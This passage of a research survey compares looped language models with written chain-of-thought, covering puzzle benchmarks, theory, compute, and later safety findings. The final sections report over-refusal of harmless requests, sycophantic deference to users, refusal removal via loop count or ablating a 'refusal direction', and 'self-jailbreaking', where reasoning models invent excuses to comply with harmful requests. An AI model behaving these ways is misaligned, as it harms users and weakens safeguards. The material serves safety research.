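The last row covers puzzles that both models had solved within 36 updates. After TRM found a solution, its state almost stopped changing but then started to change again, and the first solutions disappeared nine updates later. TRM has a re-read loop, so it keeps the question, but it can lose its progress because each new state completely replaces the last one.

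InfiLoop blends the new state with the old one:

h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t) × (z(t) − h(t−1))

Here h is the state that the model carries forward, z is the block's newest output, and γ is the share of the way that the state moves towards it. To set γ, the model gives each output a weight e and keeps a running total D of past weights, which shrinks by a factor β at every step:

γ(t) = e(t) / (β × D(t−1) + e(t))

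In the trained model, β is about 0.44. If all outputs have the same weight, γ settles at 0.56. After many such outputs, one with half the usual weight would move the state 39% of the way, and one with eight times the usual weight would move it 91%.

The model learned to use this range without direct labels showing which outputs to trust. On average, γ was about 0.40 before the model found a solution and 0.91 at the update that completed the grid. The median score (the logarithm of e) was 7.25 for outputs that decoded to a correct grid and 2.75 for those with 20 wrong cells, so the score can serve as a rough check of the answer.

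However, most of InfiLoop's advantage may come from the blending itself. At 1,872 layer passes, the full model solved 90.9% of the puzzles, a version trained without the score solved 84.1%, and TRM solved 58.1%.

InfiLoop kept its finished grids and continued to fix wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 86.5% at 936 layer passes to 90.9% at 1,872, a net correction of about a third of the remaining errors. Progress then slowed sharply, with accuracy reaching 92.4% at 3,744 passes and 92.74% at 24,960.

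The evidence about TRM is less consistent. In the experiment above, its accuracy peaked at 62.2% and then fell as it continued to loop. In the same paper's longer depth study, a retrained TRM reached 83.65% at 24,960 passes, so more looping does not always make it worse. Li and colleagues also report 97.9% for the complete InfiLoop system on Sudoku-Extreme, the same as QRR's headline score, but do not explain why this differs from the 92.74% in the depth study. The 800,000-parameter model in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) had already beaten earlier small recurrent models on this benchmark, so 97.9% may not be the record.

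### When the answer is harder to check

Sudoku suits this kind of correction unusually well because a wrong digit usually conflicts with another in its row, column or box, which gives evidence of the error. InfiLoop was also trained on about a million variants of 1,000 solved puzzles. The models differ less in the scores that Li and colleagues list for other tasks. Maze-Hard asks for the shortest path through a maze. The two ARC-AGI benchmarks require the model to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one, with two attempts allowed.

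| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| FPRM | 94.2% | 87.0% | 47.5% | 6.2% |
| InfiLoop | 97.9% | 87.4% | 49.1% | 13.6% |

InfiLoop beats TRM by 23 points on Sudoku but by only 2 to 6 points on the other tasks. In ARC, a finished grid may look orderly and still follow the wrong rule, so the model has less to check its answer against. We can't tell from these scores whether InfiLoop produces better first drafts or revises them better. Several language models scored 0% on Sudoku-Extreme in the same comparison, but they are older than the benchmark and did not train on its puzzles, so the gap is little evidence about how looping itself compares with written reasoning.

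Another problem with Maze-Hard is that some mazes have several shortest paths, but the scoring accepts only one. A model that switches from the accepted path to an equally short one therefore appears to have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. *Proximal Targets* (2026) addresses the problem of multiple solutions in training, using Sudoku puzzles with so few clues that many solutions are possible. A conventional solver turns the network's current draft into a correct solution, which becomes the target for the next pass. In one puzzle with more than 10,000 solutions, the solver would have changed 54 cells of the random starting grid, 21 after the first pass, 8 after the second and none after the third. This method lets the network keep a workable draft instead of pulling it towards one fixed answer. However, it requires a solver that can turn any draft into a correct solution, which doesn't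 exist for most questions people ask a language model.

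## Which route gets further with the same computation?

The puzzle networks in the previous section use loops but do not write out their reasoning, so their results cannot show which route makes better use of computation. Theoretical work partly answers the question, because loops and written tokens add different kinds of computation. Experiments help less, because most compare looped models with ordinary ones and do not test written reasoning.

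### What a loop adds and what a token adds

If the cups in the earlier ball example are swapped 1,000 times, a model that writes can note the ball's position after each swap, which takes 1,000 written steps. A looped model can combine all the neighbouring swaps into pairs at once, then the pairs into fours, and so on. Each round halves the number of pieces, so ten rounds are enough.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a looped transformer can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading a sequence once. For n tokens, the transformer repeats a block of eight layers log₂ n times, then applies nine final layers. A model that instead writes only about log n tokens of chain-of-thought can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that fixed-depth circuits can solve using gates that take majority votes. Under standard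 conjectures, the harder state-tracking problems lie outside TC⁰, so that model cannot solve them.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers, without loops, to track shuffles of five objects. Adding about five layers doubled the sequence length a model could handle. Doubling the width of the hidden states added only about seven tokens to that length.

In the cups example, looping takes far fewer rounds than writing but more computation in total. Each of the ten rounds runs the block on all 1,000 tokens, which makes 10,000 token passes. Writing out the solution takes one pass for each of the 1,000 prompt tokens and one for each of the 1,000 tokens written, or 2,000 in all. That is about a fifth of the computation, though the count is rough because the two models may have different numbers of layers. Writing still takes much longer because 1,000 of its passes have to happen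 one after another.

Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, extend this contrast to calculations in general. They draw a calculation as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose arrows carry results from one operation to the next. The graph's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the length of its longest chain. They prove that written reasoning can do the calculation in a number of steps proportional to its size, and looping in a number proportional to its depth. Adding eight numbers pairwise takes seven additions but has a depth of only three. If every operation needs the previous result, as in repeated squaring, size and depth are equal and looping saves no steps. Xu and Sato leave the comparison of total operations to future work.

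### Finding a path through a graph

Many reasoning problems involve following links, for example to work out whether one fact implies another. In the graph version, the model has to decide whether any path leads from one node to another. Zhu and colleagues, who built Ouro, prove how many loops this can take when the model's weights store some of the links and the prompt supplies the rest. Let n be the number of nodes, and let D be the largest number of links on the shortest path between any two connected nodes. If D is at least 1, the looped transformer in their proof needs

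L = 1 + log₂ D, with the logarithm rounded up.

Its hidden states hold a table R of the pairs of nodes that it already knows to be connected. At the start, R contains the links from the prompt. Each loop then updates the table:

new R = R ∪ (R joined with R) ∪ A

A is the set of links stored in the weights, and joining R with itself connects any two known paths that meet. After the first loop, the table is sure to contain every link in A. It covers all paths of up to two links after the second loop, four after the third, and eight after the fourth.

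Zhu and colleagues compare this with the results for continuous thought and written reasoning described earlier. The last column ignores constant factors.

| Method | Sequential steps | 1,000 nodes, D = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning (best known method) | order n² | 1,000,000 |
| Continuous thought | order 1 + D | 65 |
| Looping | order 1 + log₂ D | 7 |

The table counts only steps that must happen in sequence. With ordinary matrix multiplication, each loop takes on the order of n³ operations, or about a billion for 1,000 nodes. A conventional search program would examine each link once, and a graph of this size has at most about a million links.

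The proof also assumes a convenient model whose hidden states have 2n numbers, so they grow with the graph. Each input token already lists all the prompt's links from one node. Every token can attend to every other, including later ones, and a simple on/off threshold replaces the usual normalisation. Ouro has none of these features, so the theorem doesn't show that Ouro can do this. The continuous-thought result starts from a plain list of links, and the loop count doesn't include the computation needed to group such a list by node.

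Merrill and Sabharwal's own construction for graphs has a similar hidden drawback. It needs only 32 layers for a graph of 128 nodes, and two more layers double the number of nodes it can handle. But for a graph of n nodes it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about 2.1 million for 128 nodes.

The looped search in Zhu and colleagues' proof never withdraws a conclusion. If researchers decoded an answer after each loop, "no path" could change to "path", but a correct "path" could never change back. The damage rate for those answers would be zero, and every correction would come from finishing the search. The theorem is therefore about how quickly a model can complete a calculation, not whether it can drop a conclusion it reached by mistake.

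### What written text provides in return

A looped model's state has a fixed size, with one vector for each of the n input tokens. For their result on looping, Xu and Sato therefore have to assume that the calculation never holds more than a fixed multiple of n values at once and has at most n outputs. Their result on written reasoning needs neither assumption, because every new token adds to the model's memory.

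Some calculations also have no known parallel shortcut. Merrill and Sabharwal's example is working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. A looped model whose number of loops grows only with log n could not do this unless fast parallel methods exist for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently. A model can write down each gate's result in turn. A looped model could also do this with enough loops, but it would save little time on a deep circuit.

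Written reasoning also lets a model sample alternatives, since the software can draw each token at random. Xu and Sato use the example of estimating how many solutions a set of constraints has. For some of these counting problems, researchers know efficient randomized methods but no efficient deterministic ones. If no efficient deterministic method exists, written reasoning with sampling can solve a problem that a deterministic looped model cannot solve in any polynomial number of loops.

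They also show how repeated sampling can make an unreliable model dependable. Suppose a line of reasoning leads to a good prediction of the next token with probability ½ + γ. The median prediction from k independent attempts is then good with probability at least 1 − δ if

k ≥ (2/γ²) × ln(V/δ)

where V is the number of possible tokens. With two possible tokens and δ at 1%, this takes about 1,060 attempts if each succeeds 60% of the time, and about 170 if each succeeds 75% of the time. The attempts have to be independent. A model that continues after "Wait" has its earlier reasoning in front of it, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

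This advantage comes more from randomness than from text. The theorem concerns a looped model with no randomness, but a looped language model can also sample its output tokens, and Huginn starts its loops from random noise.

Text also keeps intermediate results fixed. A correct result stays in the context, while a loop can overwrite it, as TRM did with finished Sudoku grids, but mistakes stay in the context too. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) argues that a written token forces every later token to build on a single choice, whereas later loops can adjust the numbers in a hidden state and reduce an early error. Chen's results do not show such repairs. On a task that requires tracing family relations through several shuffled sentences, accuracy fell steadily as the chains grew longer. Chen explains the fall by supposing that the model does not repair its wrong steps, so if it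 got each link right 95% of the time, it would solve a five-link chain 77% of the time.

### Loops compared with separate layers

Most experiments test whether repeating a block works as well as adding new layers. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models that each passed every token through 20 layers. Some had 20 separate layers, while others had four separate layers and a shared block that ran two, four or eight times. Models of the same width used nearly the same number of operations per token and, for a given training budget, were trained on nearly the same amount of text, but those with a shared block had fewer parameters.

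The researchers fitted one formula to all the results, in which a looped model performs like an ordinary model with this many parameters:

effective parameters = N(once) + r^φ × N(loop)

N(once) counts the parameters that each token uses once, N(loop) counts those in the shared block, and r is the number of loops. An extra loop would be worth as much as a new block if φ were 1, and nothing if φ were 0. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Running a block four times was therefore worth about 1.9 separate blocks, and running it eight times about 2.6. A 410-million-parameter model with four loops predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion.

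The exponent depends on the model's design and training. It rose to 0.65 when the researchers gave the model two parallel streams of hidden states between loops. It fell to 0.38 when they sent corrections back through only the last half of the loops during training, a common way to save computation. These figures describe how well the models predict text. On mathematics word problems and simple reasoning tasks, the differences between looped and ordinary models were no larger than the variation between runs.

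Zhu and colleagues also found that separate layers did better than looped ones when they trained small models on 20 billion tokens. Models with four loops scored 2.5 to 3.9 points lower on average across six benchmarks than models with separate layers and the same number of layer applications. But looped models did better on arithmetic modulo 23, where the models had to answer without writing any steps. The table gives accuracy on the longest expressions in each test, from the best of three runs. Every model applied 12 layers in total.

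| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 6 layers, 2 loops | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, 4 loops | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, 6 loops | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |

These results are compatible with the scaling study. Predicting ordinary text requires many stored facts, which extra loops do not supply. Long arithmetic expressions require few facts but many repetitions of the same operations, and a shared block has to learn those operations only once. A model that could write out its steps could instead work through the expression one operation at a time, but Zhu and colleagues did not compare looping with this approach.

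Ouro's best-known results come from models that both loop and write out a chain of thought. On OlympiadBench, the 2.6-billion-parameter Thinking model scored 76.4%, against 75.3% for Qwen3-8B. Ouro has fewer parameters but does more computation per token, because it runs through them four times. That makes about 10.4 billion parameter uses per token, roughly 30% more than Qwen's 8 billion. The two models also had different training data.

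### Problems longer than those in training

Chen tested whether looping helps a model solve longer problems than those it was trained on. Chen trained a single looped layer to find paths of one to five links, then tested it on paths of up to 12. An attention mask let information cross only one link per loop, which ruled out the doubling method in Zhu and colleagues' proof. Accuracy stayed at chance until the number of loops reached the number of links, then jumped to nearly 100%. The model could solve paths of up to eight links but not ten. An ordinary transformer with about four times as many parameters scored 77% at six links and fell to chance at eight.

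The advantage did not extend to every task. On nested logic formulas deeper than those in training, the looped model scored 95% and an ordinary transformer with more than six times as many parameters scored 97%. Both models trained on the same kinds of problem, but Chen did not match their parameter counts or report how many operations they used. Extra loops did little or no harm on any task, even when the model ran 20 or 24. Chen varied the number of loops at random during training, as Huginn's developers did. This may explain why the model held up better than Ouro beyond its usual range of loops.

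Chen also found a drawback in training every loop to give an answer. A wider version of the model solved 84% of ten-link problems when only the last loop was scored in training, but it fell to chance when the average score across all loops made up a tenth of the training objective. After one loop, the model trained on all loops answered 69.4% of 12-link questions correctly, although the mask should have limited it to about 50%. It had apparently learned to guess from other features of the graph. Ouro's training also scores every loop, so some of the early answers researchers decode from it could be similar guesses. But scoring the early loops worked well on Popescu and colleagues' arithmetic task, so the effect seems to depend on the problem.

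### How many loops are worth running?

In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied the number of loops in a much larger model. They trained four versions of a seven-billion-parameter coding model from scratch, with one to four loops, on 18 trillion tokens each. All four had the same number of parameters and the same instruction tuning.

The design also keeps delay and memory nearly constant. In an ordinary looped model, a token's second loop can't start until its first loop finishes. This design starts the second loop from the previous token's first-loop state, which is already available, so the hardware can run both loops at once. Later loops reuse the memory from the first loop and add only a short window of 64 recent tokens.

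| Loops | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4% | 43.0% | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| 2 | 35.4% | 64.4% | 31.0% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 27.6% | 11.0% | 36.9% |
| 4 | 24.5% | 22.4% | 9.3% | 34.3% |

A second loop improved results a great deal, but a third made them worse than with one loop. This does not contradict the scaling study, because Yang and colleagues held parameters constant and let computation grow, so the two-loop model does about twice as much computation per token as the one-loop model. The results do not show whether an ordinary model with twice as many layers would have done even better.

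Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to the borrowed state. Each added loop starts from information about the wrong token, and they argue that this harm stays constant while the benefit shrinks. They report that the harm is 30 to 45 times the benefit, but they measure the harm as a distance between hidden states and the benefit as a change in output probabilities, so the ratio has no clear meaning. The benefit measure also counts any change in a prediction, whether or not the prediction improved. In the four-loop model, the measured benefit was 1.75 for the second loop, 1.32 for the third and 1.58 for the fourth, a modest decline compared with the drop in scores. All the looped versions borrow states, so the limit of two loops may not apply to ordinary looping.

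### Delay and memory

Schwethelm and colleagues' way of counting operations gives a rough price for both routes. For a prompt of n tokens and T written tokens:

operations ≈ 2 × (N(once) + r × N(loop)) × (n + T)

In a model like Ouro, where nearly all the parameters are in the loop, doubling the number of loops takes about as much computation as doubling the total text. Four loops over 2,200 tokens take about the same computation as two loops over 4,400. This comparison leaves out attention, which takes more computation as the text gets longer.

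Looping adds little delay when the model answers right away, but it slows down every token of a long written solution. The hardware can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so an extra loop over even a long prompt adds only one more pass through the block to the waiting time. But the model writes tokens one at a time, and each has to go through every loop before the next can start.

Written tokens also take up memory, because each one adds to the KV cache. Ouro can use just one of its four caches while generating text, but it needs all four while processing the prompt. Sharing caches during prompt processing lowered its GSM8K score by more than 10 points.

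Chen estimates the cache of an ordinary model that writes T reasoning tokens, relative to the memory of a single looped layer, as

(1 + T/n) × number of layers

For a 24-layer model with a 1,000-token prompt, using one layer in place of 24 contributes a factor of 24 to the saving. Avoiding written reasoning contributes a factor of only 1.06 when the reasoning is 64 tokens long, but 11 when it is 10,000 tokens long. So for short reasoning, nearly all of the saving comes from using fewer layers. Chen's looped layer also gives a single answer and can discard its working after each loop. A looped model that writes long solutions can't discard its working as freely. Chen compares looping with written reasoning only on memory and delay, not on accuracy.

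### Both routes in the same model

Yang and colleagues also tested whether looping and written chain-of-thought work well together. They fine-tuned the two-loop model to write out its reasoning and compared it with the version that answers directly.

| Benchmark | Two loops, direct answer | Two loops, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4% | 62.3% |
| CRUX | 86.9% | 93.5% |
| MultiPL-E | 73.9% | 77.8% |
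| FullStackBench | 47.2% | 49.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 23.7% | 26.4% |

On LiveCodeBench, the second loop added 8.0 points, and written reasoning added another 26.9. Yang and colleagues say that written reasoning did not help the one-loop model on these tasks, and they conclude that the two methods together add more than the sum of their separate gains. That claim depends on how the one-loop model scores with written reasoning, but their side-by-side scores cover only the two-loop model. It would be unusual for written reasoning not to help the one-loop model, given how much it helps ordinary models elsewhere. The version that writes also uses more tokens and had extra training on reasoning traces, so its larger gain does not mean that writing is the better use of the same computation.

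A rough comparison using Zhu and colleagues' results favors extra loops over a second attempt. On AIME 2025, the 1.4-billion-parameter Thinking model scored 25.0% with two loops and 46.3% with four. If its solutions were equally long in both cases, two attempts with two loops would take about as much computation as one attempt with four. Two independent attempts with two loops would score at most 1 − 0.75², or 43.8%, even if an answer key were used to pick the better one.

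The result for the larger model is less clear. It scored 40.7% with two loops and 50.3% with four, while two attempts could reach at most 64.8% with perfect selection. It had already reached 50.7% with three loops, so the fourth added nothing. Both models were trained mostly with four loops, which puts the two-loop setting at a disadvantage. A model trained to use two loops might do better with them, as Yang and colleagues' model did.

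### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how often looping and writing turn wrong answers right, or right answers wrong, when both use the same amount of computation. Luo and Yu counted both kinds of change across Huginn's loops, and the studies of review prompts counted them in written answers. But those studies used different models, questions and kinds of first answer, so their rates don't show which route is more reliable.

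A direct test would need one looped model trained to write reasoning at several loop counts, so that no setting was unfamiliar. The model would work on each problem with two loops per token until it wrote its first candidate answer. Researchers would save its state at that point and compare different ways of using the same number of further operations. If the prompt had 200 tokens and the reasoning so far had 1,800, two extra loops over all 2,000 tokens would take about as many operations as writing 2,000 new tokens with two loops each. A fresh attempt would take roughly the same number, so researchers could also test whether either form of reconsidering does better than starting again.

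Researchers would then measure each method's correction and damage rates, using prompts that don't suggest the first answer might be wrong. Because some answers would change by chance, they would also need to sample the answer again from the saved state without further reasoning. Small benchmarks such as AIME, which has 30 problems a year, could not settle the question. Distinguishing a damage rate of 2% from one of 4% at the usual 5% significance and 80% power would require about 1,100 correct first answers for each method.

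Even with the same number of operations, writing new tokens would take much longer than running extra loops, because the model would have to generate the tokens one at a time, while the loops could process all 2,000 existing tokens in parallel. The extra loops could also change the final answer without changing the written reasoning above it, so the experiment should record how often the new answer contradicts that reasoning, as well as whether the answer is right.

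## Can either route change a refusal, a deferential answer or a moral judgement?

Most of the experiments so far used problems with known answers. More computation can also change whether a model refuses a dangerous request, gives way to a user's opinion or approves of an action in a moral dilemma, but researchers often have no answer key to show whether such a change is an improvement.

### Scoring a verdict without an answer key

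Calculating the correction and damage rates requires knowing which first answers were right. If a model changes its verdict on a dilemma from "acceptable" to "wrong", the change is a correction under one moral view and damage under another. Counting changed verdicts therefore measures how often a model changes its answer, but not whether the new answers are better.

Refusals are the easiest case, because a written policy can label requests as harmful or harmless. A model can then make two kinds of error, helping with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, combine them in one score:

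refusal gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model scores zero if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. The score is only as reliable as the policy and the judge applying it, and it doesn't measure whether the model was right to refuse or answer requests that the policy doesn't cover.

Where no policy applies, researchers can reword a question and check whether the verdict stays the same. Suppose a model gives the better verdict with probability a, independently for each of two wordings. The two verdicts then agree with probability

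a² + (1 − a)²

This is 82% whether a is 0.9 or 0.1. If the verdicts are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, but a model may be consistent only because it makes the same mistake every time.

### Refusals across loops

Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only replies rated 5 counted as harmful. In both sizes of the base model, harmful replies became less common as the number of loops rose from one to eight, although most of the training had used four. With four loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter Thinking model gave harmful replies to about three requests (0.9%) and the larger Thinking model to about one (0.3%).

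Zhu and colleagues also plotted the hidden states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions that all began with "How to". The two groups moved further apart with more loops, and most of the unsafe replies were to questions near the boundary between them. They suggest that Ouro gives some unsafe replies because it has trouble distinguishing harmful questions from harmless ones, and that extra loops help it distinguish them.

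Two later studies report, for each number of loops, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply and the share of harmless requests that the model refused. Each cell gives the two figures in that order. Azizi and colleagues used 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) averaged results over four sets of harmful requests and used 250 harmless ones.

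| Study and model | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi and colleagues, Ouro-1.4B | 27.0% / 40.0% | 23.6% / 15.1% | 11.7% / 12.0% | 7.9% / 15.0% |
| Azizi and colleagues, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 62.2% / 17.3% | 20.5% / 6.2% | 5.4% / 7.2% | 3.8% / 4.6% |
| Azizi and colleagues, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 34.4% / 13.3% | 5.4% / 6.1% | 3.8% / 6.5% | 3.5% / 5.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, Ouro-1.4B | 25.9% / 14.4% | 39.3% / 7.6% | 26.9% / 9.2% | 24.4% / 10.0% |
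| Wang and colleagues, Ouro-2.6B | 41.1% / 12.0% | 21.7% / 10.0% | 29.6% / 11.6% | 28.3% / 11.2% |

In Azizi and colleagues' results, both kinds of error were less common at four loops than at one, so the models did not simply become more cautious. Wang and colleagues found no steady improvement. Part of the difference may come from how the studies handled incoherent replies. Azizi and colleagues dropped them, which removed 41.5% of Ouro-1.4B's replies to harmful requests at one loop, while Wang and colleagues report no such filter. Incoherent replies cannot explain the large gap between the two studies' rates at four loops (7.9% and 24.4%), because Ouro-1.4B's replies were mostly coherent by then. The choice of requests and judge seems to matter as much as the number of loops. When Wang and colleagues used prompts designed to defeat refusals, both models gave harmful replies more often at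 four loops than at one.

### Reconsideration or better reading?

Each figure in the table comes from a separate run, in which the model used a fixed number of loops for its whole reply. The model did not start with an unsafe answer and then withdraw it in any run. The change between runs could still come from the model reading the request better, as Zhu and colleagues suggest.

Azizi and colleagues' probe results are evidence against that explanation. A probe on Ouro-1.4B's hidden states separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.960 after one loop and 0.982 after four loops. Zhu and colleagues' plot shows only the directions in which the hidden states vary most, so a distinction that a trained probe detects may not appear in it.

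The later loops seem to connect this information to the decision to refuse. Azizi and colleagues used the same difference-of-averages method as Cox and colleagues to find a "refusal direction", which separates requests the model refused from those it answered. In Ouro-1.4B, the directions after one loop and after four had a cosine similarity of only 0.41, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Removing the four-loop direction from the hidden states cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 13%, so the model depends on that direction to refuse.

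Adding the direction back at one loop raised the smaller Thinking model's refusals of harmful requests from 32% to 91%, and of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. In the other two models, it raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts, which suggests that the early loops are missing something besides this direction.

Much of the early weakness comes from training. Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Ouro-1.4B on the same refusal examples. One version learned only from the last loop's output, and another learned from the output of a randomly chosen loop for each example.

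| Training and measure | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last loop, harmful replies | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Last loop, harmless requests refused | 86.5% | 44.9% | 26.4% | 23.6% |
| Random loop, harmful replies | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Random loop, harmless requests refused | 58.5% | 27.5% | 20.5% | 17.6% |

After either kind of training, the model needed only one loop to refuse almost every harmful request. Extra loops now mainly reduced refusals of harmless requests, so looping can increase or decrease refusals, depending on what the early loops have learned. Huginn rarely refused requests, so the researchers first trained it to refuse by supervising its last loop. It then gave harmful replies to 19.4% of harmful requests at four loops and 3.1% at 32. Training with random numbers of loops kept the rate at or below 4.0% throughout.

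Extra loops probably also turn some correct decisions into wrong ones. Azizi and colleagues calculated the refusal gap Ouro-1.4B would have if someone who knew every outcome chose the number of loops for each request. The gap would be 0.896 with an average of 1.52 loops, higher than the model's own gap at four. The model must therefore handle some requests correctly with fewer loops and wrongly with all four, although some of the improvement could be luck from having several depths to choose from. The model's own exit gate did not help, since it used almost the same number of loops on harmful and harmless requests.

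Continuous thought has received much less attention. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) notes that the papers introducing Coconut, CODI and Huginn included no safety evaluations.

### Reasoning about a policy before answering

Written reasoning lets a model consult a policy explicitly. In 2024, Guan and colleagues introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to identify the relevant safety policy and reason about it before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the general method. Each training request belongs to a safety category with its own policy. A reasoning model, the teacher, writes both reasoning and an answer, and a student model learns to reproduce them. In Guan and colleagues' version, the student could be the same model as the teacher, while later researchers used different models.

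*STAR-1* (2025) is an open, 1,000-example version of this training data. Its eight policies draw on the usage rules of leading AI companies, and each states an objective and rules for responding.

A small amount of such data can have a large effect. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, added 50 *STAR-1* examples to the 1,000 science and mathematics traces used to train a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. In about 37% of its safe responses, it still made excuses for the request in its reasoning before refusing. These are some of the clearest cases of a model considering a harmful answer in writing and then rejecting it.

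A model that rejects its draft answer in writing may already have produced harmful text, though. Before applying preference training, Wang and colleagues trained Ouro on examples in which a model drafts an answer and then checks it against a policy. In one case, a model trained this way outlined its intended answer, found that it broke the policy and refused. The classifier still counted the response as harmful, and they attribute such cases to unsafe content or plans left in the text. A looped model that changed its answer before writing anything would leave no such draft.

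### Reasoning that weakens a refusal

Training a model on reasoning without safety examples can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Yong and Bach tested several open models on 313 harmful requests before and after reasoning training in subjects such as mathematics and code. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. In 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, the reasoning trace contained at least one sentence justifying compliance, for example by assuming a harmless purpose that the user never mentioned. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking.

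In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning also described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. As with Ouro at one loop, a model could identify a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

To test the effect of the excuses, the researchers regenerated them until they no longer argued for complying, then compared the hidden states after the originals and the replacements. The originals moved the hidden states towards compliance by 3.1 units on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9. The replacements barely changed either. Strengthening perceived harm immediately after an excuse also restored many refusals.

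However, the written excuses explain only part of the increase, because at least 40% of the harmful answers followed reasoning that contained no such excuse. In the model that Yong and Bach examined most closely, the hidden states already leaned towards compliance at the last token of the request, before the model had written anything. Training seems to have made the model more inclined to comply from the start, as well as giving it a way to reason its way out of refusing.

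### Giving way to a user

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model adjusts its answer to please a user or match the user's stated view. On a factual question, they can compare the answer with the truth. On a question of taste or politics, they can ask the same question twice, with the user favouring a different side each time. If the model agrees with the user both times, it is following the user, whichever side is right.

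Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that written reasoning generally made final answers less sycophantic. But models sometimes still deferred to the user and supported the user's view with faulty logic, calculation errors or one-sided arguments. They deferred more often on subjective questions and when the opinion came from an authority. In three open models, the tendency to agree with the user also shifted during the reasoning, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome.

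A model may give fewer sycophantic answers because it checks the user's claims or because it has become harder to persuade. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) separates these explanations by keeping the type of task the same and varying how much work it takes to check the claim. If checking is the cause, reasoning should reduce deference mainly on claims that it enables the model to check. A model that had only become harder to persuade would also reject correct claims.

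The length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to whether it will give in to pressure. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) correlated the two in models that handle both images and text. The correlations were weak, and whether they were positive or negative varied with the model, the type of pressure, and whether the model was asked a single question or had a longer conversation. They don't show what would happen if the same model reasoned for longer, because a difficult question could lead to both longer reasoning and more deference.

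### Moral verdicts with reasoning on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios with their reasoning mode on and off. Each model answered three times in each mode, and the table compares the majority verdicts. The last column shows how often the ethical framework a model gave for its verdict, such as utilitarianism, changed.

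| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Every model changed its stated framework more often than its verdict. Some of the changes are probably noise, since the three answers within one mode already disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Claude used so few reasoning tokens that its 1% may say little about longer deliberation. (For Gemini, "off" meant the lowest available setting.)

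Reasoning may have brought the models closer together. On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But Madur picked these scenarios for that disagreement, so agreement would tend to rise on a second try even if reasoning had no effect. Agreement across all the scenarios barely changed, which implies that new disagreements elsewhere offset most of the gain. Even if the models did converge, they could have converged on the same mistake.

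The consistency checks gave mixed results. Ten of the dilemmas came in two wordings. Claude and DeepSeek each gave the same verdict on both wordings for all ten dilemmas without reasoning, and for nine with it. Another ten came in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's race, age or occupation. DeepSeek's verdict varied between versions on three of these without reasoning and on one with it, while GPT-5.5's varied on two without reasoning and on one with it. Differences of one or two dilemmas are too small to show that reasoning makes moral verdicts more consistent.

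A more elaborate justification does not necessarily lead to a different choice either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted models' explanations by stage of moral development and compared them with the actions the models chose in six dilemmas. The choice depended mostly on the dilemma and was not determined by the stage of the explanation. Nearly every model broke the rule in three of the dilemmas and followed it in another.

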